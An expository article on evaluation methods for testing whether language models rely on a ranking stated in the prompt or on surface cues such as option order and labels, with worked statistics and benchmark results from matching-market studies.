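# Order, label and wording tests of whether language models use a given preference ranking

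## Questions about a given ranking and what should not change their answers

A large language model is a program that replies to a prompt, the text a user supplies. A *given ranking* is a preference order stated in the prompt, either as one list or as separate comparisons. For example, a prompt might say that Ana ranks five foods from best to worst (soup, rice, curry, pasta, beans) and ask whether she prefers rice or pasta. The answer is rice, and it stays rice if the question mentions pasta first or labels rice B instead of A. Researchers make such changes to test whether a model uses the ranking or some irrelevant feature of the text.

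A ranking given in the prompt is different from any preferences the model may have of its own, which researchers also study. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), for example, describes a procedure in which a model chooses between two items at a time. Each pair appears in both orders, under letters drawn at random, and the procedure counts how often the model chooses each item. No choice in such a study is wrong, whereas a prompt that gives a ranking already contains the answer, so anyone can check the reply against it.

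The question behind this work arose in a study of matching markets, where two groups, such as workers and employers, rank each other and a procedure pairs them. The pairing should be stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, found that models could name the standard procedure but made mistakes carrying it out on larger markets. They therefore asked whether models reason about preferences or are "merely applying preferences in generating responses heuristically". A *heuristic* here is a rule that yields an answer without working out what the ranking implies. The strongest models answered nearly all direct questions about the preference lists correctly, but a high score alone does not show whether they reasoned about the preferences or used a heuristic.

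The difference matters once a model acts for someone. Suppose an assistant orders Ana's lunch from a menu that lists pasta above rice. If its model leans towards whichever option comes first, the menu's layout can decide what she eats, and the confirmation message presents the result as her choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, warn that an agent making purchases or scheduling commitments may do things its user never authorised while presenting them as the user's wishes. Their warning concerns rankings too incomplete to settle the choice, but Ana's ranking is complete enough to settle hers.

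### What a ranking settles

A ranking's *preference relation* is the set of facts of the form "this person prefers x to y" that the ranking states or implies. Logicians write each fact as x ≻ y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry treats asymmetry as part of what preference means, so if x ≻ y holds, y ≻ x does not. The entry also describes a long-standing convention that x ≻ y means both "x is better than y" and "y is worse than x". "Rice ranks above pasta" and "pasta ranks below rice" therefore state the same fact, and each is the *converse wording* of the other.

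A ranking of n items without ties contains n(n − 1)/2 of these facts, one per pair, so Ana's ranking of five foods contains ten. Soup ranks above four other foods, rice above three, curry above two and pasta above one.

Her ranking is *strict*, because no two foods tie, and *complete*, because it covers every pair. Other rankings lack one or both properties. Ana might like rice and pasta equally, which logicians write as rice ∼ pasta, and then the correct reply to "which does she prefer?" is "neither". Or the prompt might state only that she prefers soup to rice and curry to pasta. This is a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs but leaves others, including rice and pasta, unranked. Her preference between those two is then *undetermined*, and the correct reply is that the prompt does not give enough information to tell. A test that offers only one "can't say" option for both cases fails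 to distinguish a stated tie from missing information.

A ranking can leave some pairs of alternatives uncompared without being defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) entry describes two systems that Sören Halldén set out in 1957. Both require asymmetry, but only one requires every pair of alternatives to be comparable, while the other makes this optional.

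The property that does most of the work in these tests is *transitivity*: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. It allows a few comparisons to stand in for a whole list. Suppose the prompt contains no list and only four statements:

- Ana prefers curry to pasta.
- Ana prefers soup to rice.
- Ana prefers pasta to beans.
- Ana prefers rice to curry.

Each statement is a *premise*, a comparison that a reader can combine with others to work out the ranking. No premise compares rice with pasta, so the answer comes from joining two premises, rice ≻ curry and curry ≻ pasta. A reader can work out all six unstated comparisons in the same way.

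Philosophers dispute whether real preferences are always transitive. One counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a shopper comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball, so her preferences form a cycle. A best-to-worst list rules out such cycles, but separate comparisons alone do not, since a person could prefer rice to curry and curry to pasta and still choose pasta over rice. In the 2026 benchmark, Hosseini and colleagues count a comparison as settled whenever a chain of stated comparisons connects the two items. That is the natural reading, but a careful prompt would still state that the comparisons all come from one ranking, because without that statement a model's refusal to combine them is partly defensible.

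### The kinds of question

The simplest question is *rank retrieval*, which asks for the item at a given place or the place of a given item. For example, Ana's second choice is rice, and pasta is in fourth place. A typical example from the 2025 benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues is "Who is agent W5's, 4th-most preferred agent?"

A *pairwise comparison* asks which of two items the person prefers, as in the question about rice and pasta. The 2025 benchmark also has a version that turns the comparison into a decision. An agent already has one partner and receives a proposal from another, and the model must say whether she would accept. Similarly, suppose Ana has pasta on her tray and someone offers to swap it for rice. She should accept because she ranks rice above pasta, the same fact that answered the earlier question.

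Ranking a subset is harder. If a model is asked to put beans, rice, soup and curry in Ana's order, the correct reply is soup, rice, curry, beans, and the model must get all six pairs right to produce it. The 2026 benchmark uses four-item subsets like this one. It also includes questions that require counting across several people. Suppose Ben ranks pasta, soup, beans, rice, curry, and Chloe ranks beans, rice, soup, pasta, curry. If the model is asked how many of the three people prefer rice to pasta, the answer is two, Ana and Chloe. The model has to make the same comparison in every list and count the results correctly, and you cannot tell from a wrong total whether it made a mistake in comparing or in counting.

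The effect of swapping the options also depends on the form of the reply. If Ana prefers rice to pasta, the answer to "Does Ana prefer rice or pasta?" is "rice" whichever food comes first. The answer to "Would Ana prefer rice over pasta?" is "yes", but it becomes "no" when the foods are swapped. A tester who swaps them in a yes-or-no question must therefore reverse the expected reply, and a model with a habit of answering "yes" will be right on one version and wrong on the other.

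### Order that states the ranking and order that carries nothing

Some of the order in a prompt is part of its content. In a best-to-worst list, for example, the order is the ranking. Swapping rice and pasta in Ana's list gives soup, pasta, curry, rice, beans, which is a different set of preferences, so the correct answer changes to "pasta". Reversing the whole list also reverses the answer, unless the heading changes from "best to worst" to "worst to best". Order matters in a prose ranking too, such as "she likes soup most, then rice, then curry", because "then" indicates a lower rank.

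The options in a question, separate premises and the people in a count must also appear in some order, but no fact about Ana depends on that order.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, describe prompts of this sort as mixtures of sequences and sets. The words in a sentence form a sequence, while answer options or separate facts form a set, which has no inherent order. Language models read the whole prompt as one sequence, so writing the prompt forces an order onto the set. Egressy and Stühmer altered the internals of several models so that this order could not affect the output. They restarted the numbering of word positions from the same number for each member of a set, which preserves the word order within each member. Removing all position information would also have made the order of the options irrelevant, but it would have reduced the prompt to a bag of words, in which "Ana prefers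 rice to pasta" and "Ana prefers pasta to rice" are the same input.

The new numbering was not enough on its own. In the paper's example, one person calls Paris great and London awful, and another holds the opposite view. The model could not tell the two people apart, because nothing tied each adjective to its city. The remedy was to stop the words of one statement from drawing directly on the words of another in the same set. An order test should therefore shuffle whole statements, without moving words between statements or across the word "to".

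### Surface cues

A *surface cue* is a feature of the prompt that does not affect the correct answer, such as an option's letter, phrasing or position among the choices. A food's position in Ana's best-to-worst list is not a surface cue, so a model that picks the food ranked higher is using the list correctly.

A *position effect* is a change in how often a model chooses an option when only the option's place in the list changes. It is called *primacy* when it favours the first-listed option and *recency* when it favours the last-listed one. A *label effect* is a change in how often a model chooses an option when only the option's identifier changes, for instance from "A" to "B". These effects can vary a good deal in size within one model. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), an evaluation of Google's Gemma 4, reports primacy in all ten of its test conditions, with the effect about five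 times as strong in one condition as in another.

Position and label are easy to confuse because the first option is usually labelled A. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) separated the two using a task that involved no ranking and had no correct answer. Models chose among four meaningless codes, ZK, MP, RV and QT, which appeared in changing orders. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies and the first-listed code in only ten. Grok 3 chose the first-listed code in all 50 of its replies and RV in eleven. Counted by code alone, Grok 3's choices would have looked fairly even. Since any code was acceptable, these figures measure leanings rather than mistakes. They don't show whether a leaning survives when the prompt contains a reason to choose otherwise.

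For questions with correct answers, Satla and Nagaraj separately relabelled the options while leaving their contents in the same order, and reordered the options while leaving each label attached to its content. An ordinary swap from "(A) rice, (B) pasta" to "(A) pasta, (B) rice" moves rice to second place and also gives it a new letter, so either could be responsible if the model's answer changes.

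A heuristic may rely on a surface cue or use only part of the ranking. In a 2026 study, Hosseini and colleagues asked questions that the comparisons in the prompt did not settle, and some models chose between two items by counting how many others each one beat. Ana's four premises show how this method can fail. Rice and pasta each win one stated comparison, so they tie. If a fifth premise says that Ana prefers pasta to lentils, pasta leads by two to one, but the answer is still rice because the chain from rice through curry to pasta still holds. In the same study, models also used a cruder heuristic, completing a partial list by adding the missing items in alphabetical order.

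### Ana's question in five equivalent versions

Each row below the original changes the presentation but not Ana's preferences. The last column gives a rule that leads to the wrong answer in that row.

| Version | What the model reads | Correct answer | A rule that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Best to worst: soup, rice, curry, pasta, beans. Which does Ana prefer, (A) rice or (B) pasta? | Rice | Take the food that comes first in the alphabet |
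| Options swapped | Same list. Which does Ana prefer, (B) pasta or (A) rice? | Rice | Take the first-listed option |
| Letters swapped | Same list. Which does Ana prefer, (B) rice or (A) pasta? | Rice | Take option A |
| Shuffled premises | Ana prefers curry to pasta, soup to rice, pasta to beans, and rice to curry. Which does she prefer, (A) rice or (B) pasta? | Rice | Take the food that the prompt mentions first |
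| Converse wording | Pasta ranks below curry, rice below soup, beans below pasta, and curry below rice. Which does Ana prefer, (A) rice or (B) pasta? | Rice | Treat the first food in each comparison as the better one |
| Reversed question | Same list as the original. Which does Ana like less, (A) rice or (B) pasta? | Pasta | Take the food nearer the top of the list |

Every change in the table is a *perturbation*, a controlled change to the prompt whose effect on the correct answer is known in advance. The first four changed versions have the same correct answer as the original, so the model should name the same food as before. This is called *invariance*. When the letters are swapped, rice becomes option B, so the correct letter changes even though the food does not. A tester who compares letters instead of foods will wrongly record a change in the model's choice.

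The failing rules "take the first-listed option", "take option A" and "take the food that the prompt mentions first" all give the correct answer, rice, on the original, so the original alone cannot distinguish a model that follows one of them from a model that uses Ana's ranking. The rule about converse wording fails more completely than the others. A model that always takes the first food in statements such as "pasta ranks below curry" as the winner would reverse Ana's entire ranking to beans, pasta, curry, rice, soup, so its answers would be consistent with one another but wrong on every pair.

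The reversed question is equivalent in a looser sense. It depends on the same fact, rice ≻ pasta, but the correct answer is pasta instead of rice, so a model that repeats its earlier answer is wrong. The alphabetical rule gives pasta in every row of the table, so it is wrong in the first five rows and right in the last, which is the reversed question.

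## What a changed or unchanged answer can prove

In software testing, a *metamorphic relation* is a known link between a change to a program's input and the change this should cause in its output. Testers devised the idea for programs whose correct output nobody can look up. For example, a tester may not know the shortest distance between two towns on a map of two-way roads, but a program that calculates it must give the same distance in both directions. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as an implication: if inputs x₁ and x₂ are related in a certain way, then the outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must also be related in a certain way. For Ana's question, x₂ might be x₁ with the options swapped, and both replies must name the same food.

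The prompt contains Ana's ranking, so a tester can mark each reply without a metamorphic relation. The relation helps explain the marks. If two prompts differ in only one feature and the replies differ, either that feature or chance caused the difference.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correctness. A program that violates the relation therefore has a fault. Passing is much weaker evidence that a program is correct, because many faulty programs also satisfy the relation. If the model's answer changes with the order of the options, something other than Ana's ranking affected at least one reply, but the model may still have used the ranking.

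### Answers that must stay and answers that must reverse

A model that replies "rice" to every prompt passes every test that swaps the options, changes their letters, shuffles the premises or rewords the comparisons, even though it doesn't use the ranking. To detect this, a tester has to make "pasta" the correct answer, either by exchanging rice and pasta in Ana's list or by asking which of the two she likes less.

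Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 papers, and several of them apply to rankings. Rephrasing a comparative sentence in the question or reversing the order of the sentences in the background text should not change the answer. Replacing the comparative word with its antonym should produce a different answer, but a model that switches from "rice" to "I can't tell" also meets that requirement. With a given ranking, the tester knows the correct answer is "pasta" and can require it.

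A model can pass both kinds of test and still be wrong every time. Suppose Ana ranks rice above pasta, and a model always picks the lower-ranked food. It picks pasta, still picks pasta when the options change places, and switches to rice when the two foods trade places in her ranking. Comparing the answers only with each other would not reveal the error, so the test also has to measure accuracy.

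### Neutrality and anonymity

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has names for two of these requirements. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) defines *neutrality* as a voting rule treating all candidates equally, so if two candidates trade names on every ballot, they must also trade names in the result. *Anonymity* means that the result doesn't depend on which voter cast which ballot.

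Neutrality requires that swapping "rice" and "pasta" throughout Ana's ranking changes the correct answer from rice to pasta. A model that leans towards the word "rice" will answer correctly more often before the swap than after it.

Anonymity applies only to questions that are not about a particular person. Ana and Chloe prefer rice to pasta, and Ben prefers pasta to rice. The number of people who prefer rice is still two if Ana and Ben trade lists or if the prompt describes Chloe first. But if Ana and Ben trade lists, the answer to "which does Ana prefer?" changes from rice to pasta.

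Lackner and Skowron also point out that a rule that always returns exactly one winner cannot be neutral. If every voter approves the same two candidates and there is one seat, the rule has to favour one of them. Similarly, if Ana likes rice and pasta equally and the prompt requires one food, her ranking gives no reason to pick either. The choice has to depend on a name, a place, a letter or chance, as with the meaningless codes that Satla and Nagaraj used.

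### Estimating reliance from two orders

Suppose a tester asks a model a large set of two-option questions twice, once with the correct food listed first and once with it listed last. The model is right 96% of the time when the correct food comes first and 78% when it comes last. This difference shows that position affects the model's answers, but it doesn't measure how often the model used the ranking.

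In one simple account, the *mixture* account, the model does one of three things on each reply. With probability r it follows the preference relation and answers correctly. With probability f it picks the first-listed option regardless of the ranking, and with probability l it likewise picks the last-listed one. Thus r + f + l = 1.

When the correct food comes first, the model is right if it follows the relation or picks the first option, so its accuracy is r + f. When the correct food comes last, its accuracy is r + l. Adding the two gives 2r + f + l, which equals 1 + r. Therefore

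r = (accuracy with the correct food first) + (accuracy with it last) − 1.

With the figures above, r = 0.96 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.74, which leaves f = 0.22 and l = 0.04. On this account, the model disregarded the ranking in 26% of its replies but was wrong in only 13%, because choosing by position picks the correct food half the time.

The formula has a longer history in statistics. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls the same quantity *informedness* and defines it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than due to chance. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) identifies it with Youden's J, an established statistic.

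The estimate can be wrong because some rules pick the same food in both orders without using the ranking. Let c be the share of questions on which the model picks the correct food in both orders, and w the share on which it picks the wrong food in both. The two accuracies are then c + f and c + l, and their sum minus 1 is c − w. A rule based on food names doesn't bias the estimate if it is right half the time, because it adds equally to c and w. But if the preferred food comes earlier in the alphabet in three quarters of the questions, a model that always picks the alphabetically earlier food scores 75% in both orders, and the formula gives r = 0.5. To prevent this, the tester has to swap the foods' names as well as their positions.

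*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows the problem on a different task. Three models saw the answer options for 400 legal questions without the questions, with the correct option placed in each of four positions in turn. Their average scores stayed within 0.022 of those for the original order. Moving the options did not remove the clues in their content.

The formula gives a negative number when the model picks the lower-ranked food more often than the higher-ranked one. This would happen, for example, if the model took the first food in "pasta ranks below curry" to be the winner.

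### Another process that fits the same figures

Now suppose that the model compares the two ranks on every question, but imprecisely. The evidence for the correct food is normally distributed with mean d and standard deviation 1. The model also adds a fixed amount b, its *tilt*, to the evidence for whichever food comes first. It is right when the total favours the correct food. Its accuracy is Φ(d + b) when the correct food comes first and Φ(d − b) when it comes last, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

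Φ reaches 0.96 at about 1.75 and 0.78 at about 0.77, so d + b is about 1.75 and d − b is about 0.77. That makes d about 1.26 and b about 0.49. The tilt account fits exactly, as the mixture account did, because each has two free parameters to match two accuracies. But the mixture account implies that the model disregarded the ranking in a quarter of its replies, while the tilt account implies that it never did.

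Studies of people's choices have used both accounts. In *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) describe a task in which observers report which of two time intervals contained a faint signal. An observer who leans towards one interval gets a separate accuracy curve for each, much as in the tilt account. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) used a mixture in which a crowd worker gives an unbiased answer with some probability, and otherwise features such as an item's place on the screen drive the choice. They compared this with an earlier tilt model, which adds a position term to the difference between the items' scores. For language models that judge other models' writing, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, chose a tilt with a logistic curve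 instead of the normal curve.

Psychologists who study memory face the same ambiguity when they ask people whether they have seen a picture before. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring memory is harder than you think* that subtracting false alarms from correct recognitions assumes that a person either remembers a picture or doesn't. In the order test, the same subtraction gives r. The model picks the first option 96% of the time when that option is correct and 22% of the time when it is wrong, so r is 0.74. Another common measure, d′, assumes that memories vary continuously in strength.

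Brady and colleagues give an example in which every standard measure wrongly ranks John's memory above Tim's. Tim recognises 900 of 1,000 old pictures but also claims to recognise 500 of 1,000 new ones, while John's figures are 800 and 150. The example supposes that Tim says "old" more readily than John. If he were as strict as John, he would score 850 and 100, which is better on both counts, but this can't be worked out from a single pair of rates for each of them.

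Easier questions can distinguish the mixture from the tilt. As d grows, the evidence increasingly outweighs a fixed tilt, and the gap between the two orders shrinks toward zero. Under the mixture, the gap stays at f − l however easy the question is.

| Ease of the question (d) | Tilt: accuracy, correct food first | Tilt: accuracy, correct food last | Tilt: gap | Mixture: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
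| 0 (no usable evidence) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1.26 (the original test) | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.18 |

A gap that stays near 0.18 on very easy questions is strong evidence against a fixed tilt. Ordinary carelessness would not produce the gap either, because lapses split evenly between the two responses lower both accuracies by the same amount. Lesmes and colleagues allow for such lapses on 2% of trials, which caps accuracy at 99%.

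A gap that closes is harder to interpret, because it fits both a tilt and a model that falls back on the first option only when the comparison is difficult for it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices without a given ranking and found position effects concentrated where two options were close in value, which either explanation could account for.

Brady and colleagues recommend measuring memory at several levels of bias. A tester could do the same with option order, for instance by varying a hint that the first option is usually right, and then plot how often the model picks the first option when that option is correct against how often it does so when that option is wrong. The mixture predicts a straight line, because the two rates always differ by r, while the tilt predicts a curve.

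### Flip rates and the noise floor

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen item changes between equivalent versions of the prompt. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) calculates it separately for each perturbation strength, so that heavy rewrites aren't combined with light ones.

If a model's accuracy is 96% with the correct food first and 78% with it last, its flip rate can be anywhere from 18% to 26%. In a two-option test, a flip is a question that the model gets right in one order and wrong in the other. The rate is 26% if no question is wrong in both orders, because 22% are then right only with the correct food first and 4% only with it last. The rate is 18% if the 4% that the model gets wrong with the correct food first are also wrong with it last.

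Some flips are not caused by the perturbation. Zheng and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different replies, even when the software always selects the most probable next piece of text, because of hardware and implementation details. A tester should therefore repeat the identical prompt and count the flips, which gives a *noise floor*. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), three models had 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of tasks on which the outcome changed at least once across identical reruns. For the steadiest of the three, a typical rewording of the prompt produced about 58 times as much variation as a rerun.

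The floor, meaning the number of answers that flip between repeated runs, differs between models, so one model's figure can't be used for another. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs and found no flips for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also notes that a floor estimated from only two runs is uncertain.

A test needs to repeat both versions of the question, because the rate of chance flips can differ between them. Suppose the model in the example decides afresh on every reply and, within each order, has the same chance of success on every question. Repeating the prompt with the correct food first then produces flips on about 8% of questions (2 × 0.96 × 0.04), and repeating it with the correct food last produces flips on about 34% (2 × 0.78 × 0.22). The average floor is 21%. Comparing answers across the two orders gives 24%, so an 18-point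 difference in accuracy adds only three points of flips. If the model instead always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the floor is zero and the same accuracies imply a flip rate of at least 18% across the two orders.

The flip rate also depends on how many versions are tested. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a small model that scores a list of options without writing any text. They counted a question as flipped if any order they tried changed its answer. On a 12-option task, the flip rate was 26.7% with six orders and 35.2% with 24. For a fair noise floor, the identical prompt has to be run as many times as there are orders.

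A flip rate measures how often answers change, but not in which direction. The difference between the two accuracies is positive for primacy and negative for recency. If a model favours the first option on some questions and the last on others, this difference can be close to zero even when the flip rate is high.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows that individual answers can change while the overall rate barely does. On a test of social bias with "unknown" as one of three options, using one fixed order instead of all three changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet the model switched between "unknown" and another answer on 7.8% of questions when the options were reordered. An overall rate can also hide whether the order affects passing. The model needed to answer "unknown" at least 93% of the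 time to pass, and it reached 92.58% with that option listed first and more than 95% with it in either other position.

To judge whether a signed effect is more than chance, a tester should compare the two versions question by question. If a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly when the right food comes first and 78 when it comes last, and gets none wrong both times, then 22 are correct only in the first arrangement, 4 only in the second, and 74 in both. McNemar's test, which Khan and L use to compare models on the same items, excludes the 74 and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the other 26 at least as unevenly as 22 to 4. That probability is about 0.0005.

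The two replies to one question are not independent evidence. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas in pairs, treats each pair as one case because counting its two orders separately would double the apparent sample size. Replies to different questions about the same ranking are also linked. Ana's list yields ten comparisons, and a model that misreads pasta's position could get up to four of them wrong through that one mistake. Liu and colleagues handle a similar problem by calculating margins of error that account for judgements sharing a prompt.

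### Checking that two prompts are equivalent

A changed answer is evidence against a model only if the answer should have stayed the same. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models, examined 937 apparent failures by hand, and found that only around 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the limits of the metamorphic relations, the rules for how a model's output should respond to a changed input.

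Rewording a text can easily change its meaning by accident. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which replacing "the movie is good" with "the movie is excellent" should not change whether a program labels the sentence positive. But if a prompt ranks films by how good they are, the same replacement could move a film up the list.

When the ranking is given, a program can build both versions from the same list, work out all ten comparisons from each, and confirm that they agree. The program may still miss problems of interpretation. For example, "Ana does not prefer pasta to rice" means the same as "Ana prefers rice to pasta" only if the prompt rules out ties. A person should answer a sample of both versions without seeing the expected replies, and the tester should discard any rewrite that leads careful readers to a different answer.

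### Why averaging over orders hides a heuristic

Testers often deal with position effects by presenting every order and averaging the results. Suppose a tester asks Ana's question in every possible order and records how often the model names each food. Whatever the model does, these averages do not depend on which order the tester starts from, because the full set of orders is the same. For example, a model that always picks the first-listed option names rice half the time and pasta half the time.

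A model that gives the same answer whatever the order can look unbiased when its scores are averaged over both orders. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) presented pairs of sentences, one of them stereotypical, in both orders. One version of Alibaba's Qwen answered "yes" to essentially every item, and another answered "no". Either fixed answer scores 1.00 in one order and 0.00 in the other, so the average of 0.50 looks like no bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) makes the same point about models choosing between two texts, where the share of first-listed choices ranged from 0.109 to 0.923 across 27 runs.

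With a given ranking, the model should name rice every time, so an even split is a bad result. Averaging accuracy across the two orders can therefore hide partial reliance on position, but not total reliance. An average of 87% could come from 96% in one order and 78% in the other, or from 87% in both.

Taking a majority vote hides even more. If whether the model in the example uses the ranking varies independently from reply to reply, about 87% of its replies to each question will be correct. A vote over enough replies, split evenly between the two orders, will then be right nearly every time, even though, on the mixture account, 26% of the replies disregarded the ranking. The vote therefore won't reveal how the model answers, though it may be a sensible way to run an assistant. Voting also does little to correct errors that persist in every order. Khan and L found that it raised Laya's accuracy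 only from 69.1% to 69.7%.

Liu and colleagues show that even when averaging over both orders removes the direction of the order effect, it lowers the judge's apparent sensitivity, which is how strongly it seems to respond to differences in quality. A judge with a strong preference for the first response then looks like one that can barely tell good responses from bad. If D is the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good responses, averaging multiplies its apparent sensitivity by about 1 − D² when the responses are close in quality. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its sensitivity appears to be only 36% of the true value.

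The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each order, along with the flip rate. *What Proves You Wrong* also lists the pairs whose verdict changes with order, because an average would hide them.

### What each heuristic predicts

A tester can narrow down the possible heuristics by applying several perturbations to the same question and comparing the pattern of errors. In the table below, the original prompt reads: "Ana prefers soup to rice, rice to curry, curry to pasta, and pasta to beans. Which does she prefer, (A) rice or (B) pasta?" Each column changes one thing:

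- **Options swapped:** the question ends "(B) pasta or (A) rice", so each food keeps its letter.
- **Letters swapped:** the question ends "(B) rice or (A) pasta".
- **Premises shuffled:** the comparison of curry with pasta comes first.
- **Converse wording:** the premises keep their order but read "rice ranks below soup", and so on.
- **Names exchanged:** rice and pasta trade places in the premises but not in the question.
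- **"Likes less":** the question is which of the two foods Ana likes less.

Each cell shows the food that a rule picks, with wrong answers in bold. A model that uses a rule only some of the time will show a weaker version of that rule's pattern. The table leaves out the heuristic of counting how many stated comparisons each food wins. That heuristic gives a tie here, and rewording would not expose it.

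| Rule | Original | Options swapped | Letters swapped | Premises shuffled | Converse wording | Names exchanged | "Likes less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the preference relation | rice | rice | rice | rice | rice | pasta | pasta |
| Take the first-listed option | rice | **pasta** | rice | rice | rice | **rice** | **rice** |
| Take option A | rice | rice | **pasta** | rice | rice | **rice** | **rice** |
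| Always say "rice" | rice | rice | rice | rice | rice | **rice** | **rice** |
| Take the food that comes first in the alphabet | **pasta** | **pasta** | **pasta** | **pasta** | **pasta** | pasta | pasta |
| Take whichever of the two foods the premises mention first | rice | rice | rice | **pasta** | rice | pasta | **rice** |
| Treat the first food in each comparison as the better one | rice | rice | rice | rice | **pasta** | pasta | pasta |
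| Name the preferred food whatever the question | rice | rice | rice | rice | rice | pasta | **rice** |

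## Accuracy when the whole ranking is in the prompt

Before changing a question, a tester needs to know how often the model gets the original right. If the model answers nearly every comparison correctly, option order can't be affecting its answers much, but if it is often wrong, it could be relying on almost anything. Two studies by a group at Penn State University provide most of this baseline accuracy data.

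### Seven models on lists of 10, 20 and 50

For the 2025 benchmark, Hosseini and colleagues generated 300 matching markets, 100 each with 10, 20 and 50 agents per side. In half the markets every agent had a random ranking, and in the other half all agents on one side shared the same ranking. The 900 preference questions tested three levels of task, which were rank retrieval, pairwise comparison, and decisions on whether to accept a proposal. The sample prompts include every agent's list, so a question about one agent in the largest markets comes with 100 lists of 50 names.

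Two of the seven models were basic, and five were *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The last column of the table is for a separate task, explained below.

| Model | Type | Preference questions correct | Stable or unstable, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Basic | 52.67% | 56.76% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Basic | 58.89% | 58.38% |
| DeepSeek-70B | Reasoning | 88.67% | 77.05% |
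| Qwen-QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 96.89% | 75.05% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 96.22% | 88.19% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 98.78% | 86.67% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Reasoning | 99.67% | 92.38% |

Llama's 52.67% is better than random guessing, which would score about 35% if each level supplied a third of the questions. The figure is that low because a guess at the agent in a given place is right only once in 10, 20 or 50 tries, depending on the length of the list. A model could still score higher than 35% without using the ranking. One sample question asks whether an agent would prefer "M3 or M2 over M4". If the three names fall at random in the agent's list, the answer is "yes" two times in three, so a model that always said "yes" would get 67% of such questions right. The benchmark reports accuracy by level and list length, but not separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer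 is "no".

Gemini-2.5-Pro made three mistakes in 900 questions. If the correct answers were reasonably balanced, a habit of saying "yes" or picking the first name would be wrong about half the time, so the model could rarely have relied on one. It could still have been using a rule like "take the name nearer the top of the list", which is always right on these questions.

For the two basic models and DeepSeek-70B, accuracy depended more on the length of the lists than on the level of the question. The best models made few mistakes, most of them in the largest markets.

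### A habit of answering "unstable"

The same benchmark contains an example of how an unbalanced set of questions can make a model look more accurate than it is. A matching of men with women is stable if it has no *blocking pair*, which is a man and a woman who both prefer each other to their partners. Hosseini and colleagues showed models a matching along with everyone's rankings and asked whether it was stable.

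The two basic models called about 80% of matchings unstable whether or not they were, so they were right about 80% of the time on unstable matchings and about 20% of the time on stable ones. The formula for r from the previous section gives 0.80 + 0.20 − 1 = 0, so at face value their answers carried no information about stability.

You wouldn't guess this from the overall scores. The 1,050 questions fit a design with 600 unstable matchings and 450 stable ones, in which a model that always answered "unstable" would score 57.1%. Llama scored slightly less than that and Gemini-2.0-Flash slightly more. (Exact rates of 80% and 20% would give 54.3%, so the rounded rates may hide a little real discrimination.)

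Half of the unstable matchings had a single blocking pair, and the other half were random pairings, most of which had many. A model that checks the pairs should do better on the random ones, since any one blocking pair proves that a matching is unstable. The reasoning models did, but the basic models scored about 80% on both kinds, which suggests that they weren't checking the pairs successfully.

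The cause of these false alarms is less clear. When the researchers read the basic models' replies, they often found blocking pairs that didn't exist, which they attributed largely to misread rankings. Misreading alone could produce the whole effect. A market with ten agents a side has 90 man–woman pairs who are not partners. If a model wrongly flagged each of them with a probability of 1.8%, it would find at least one false blocking pair in about 80% of stable matchings. If misreading is the cause, false alarms should become nearly universal in markets with 50 agents a side, which have 2,450 such pairs, whereas a simple bias toward answering "unstable" wouldn't necessarily grow with the market.

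The yes-or-no reply format allows another explanation, because a bias toward answering "no" would look the same as a bias toward judging matchings unstable. Asking both "is this matching stable?" and "does it have a blocking pair?" would separate the two biases, because the two questions have opposite correct answers for the same matching.

### Men and women renamed as workers and tasks

Hosseini and colleagues also tested the effect of surface wording. They asked Gemini-2.0-Flash and o3-mini to build stable matchings in two versions of the same problem, one with men proposing to women and one with workers choosing tasks, and reported no significant difference. Since the models had to build whole matchings, this is at best indirect evidence about questions on a single ranking.

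Gemini-2.0-Flash's results are not very informative because it solved at most 8% of markets of any kind in either version, which left little room for its accuracy to drop.

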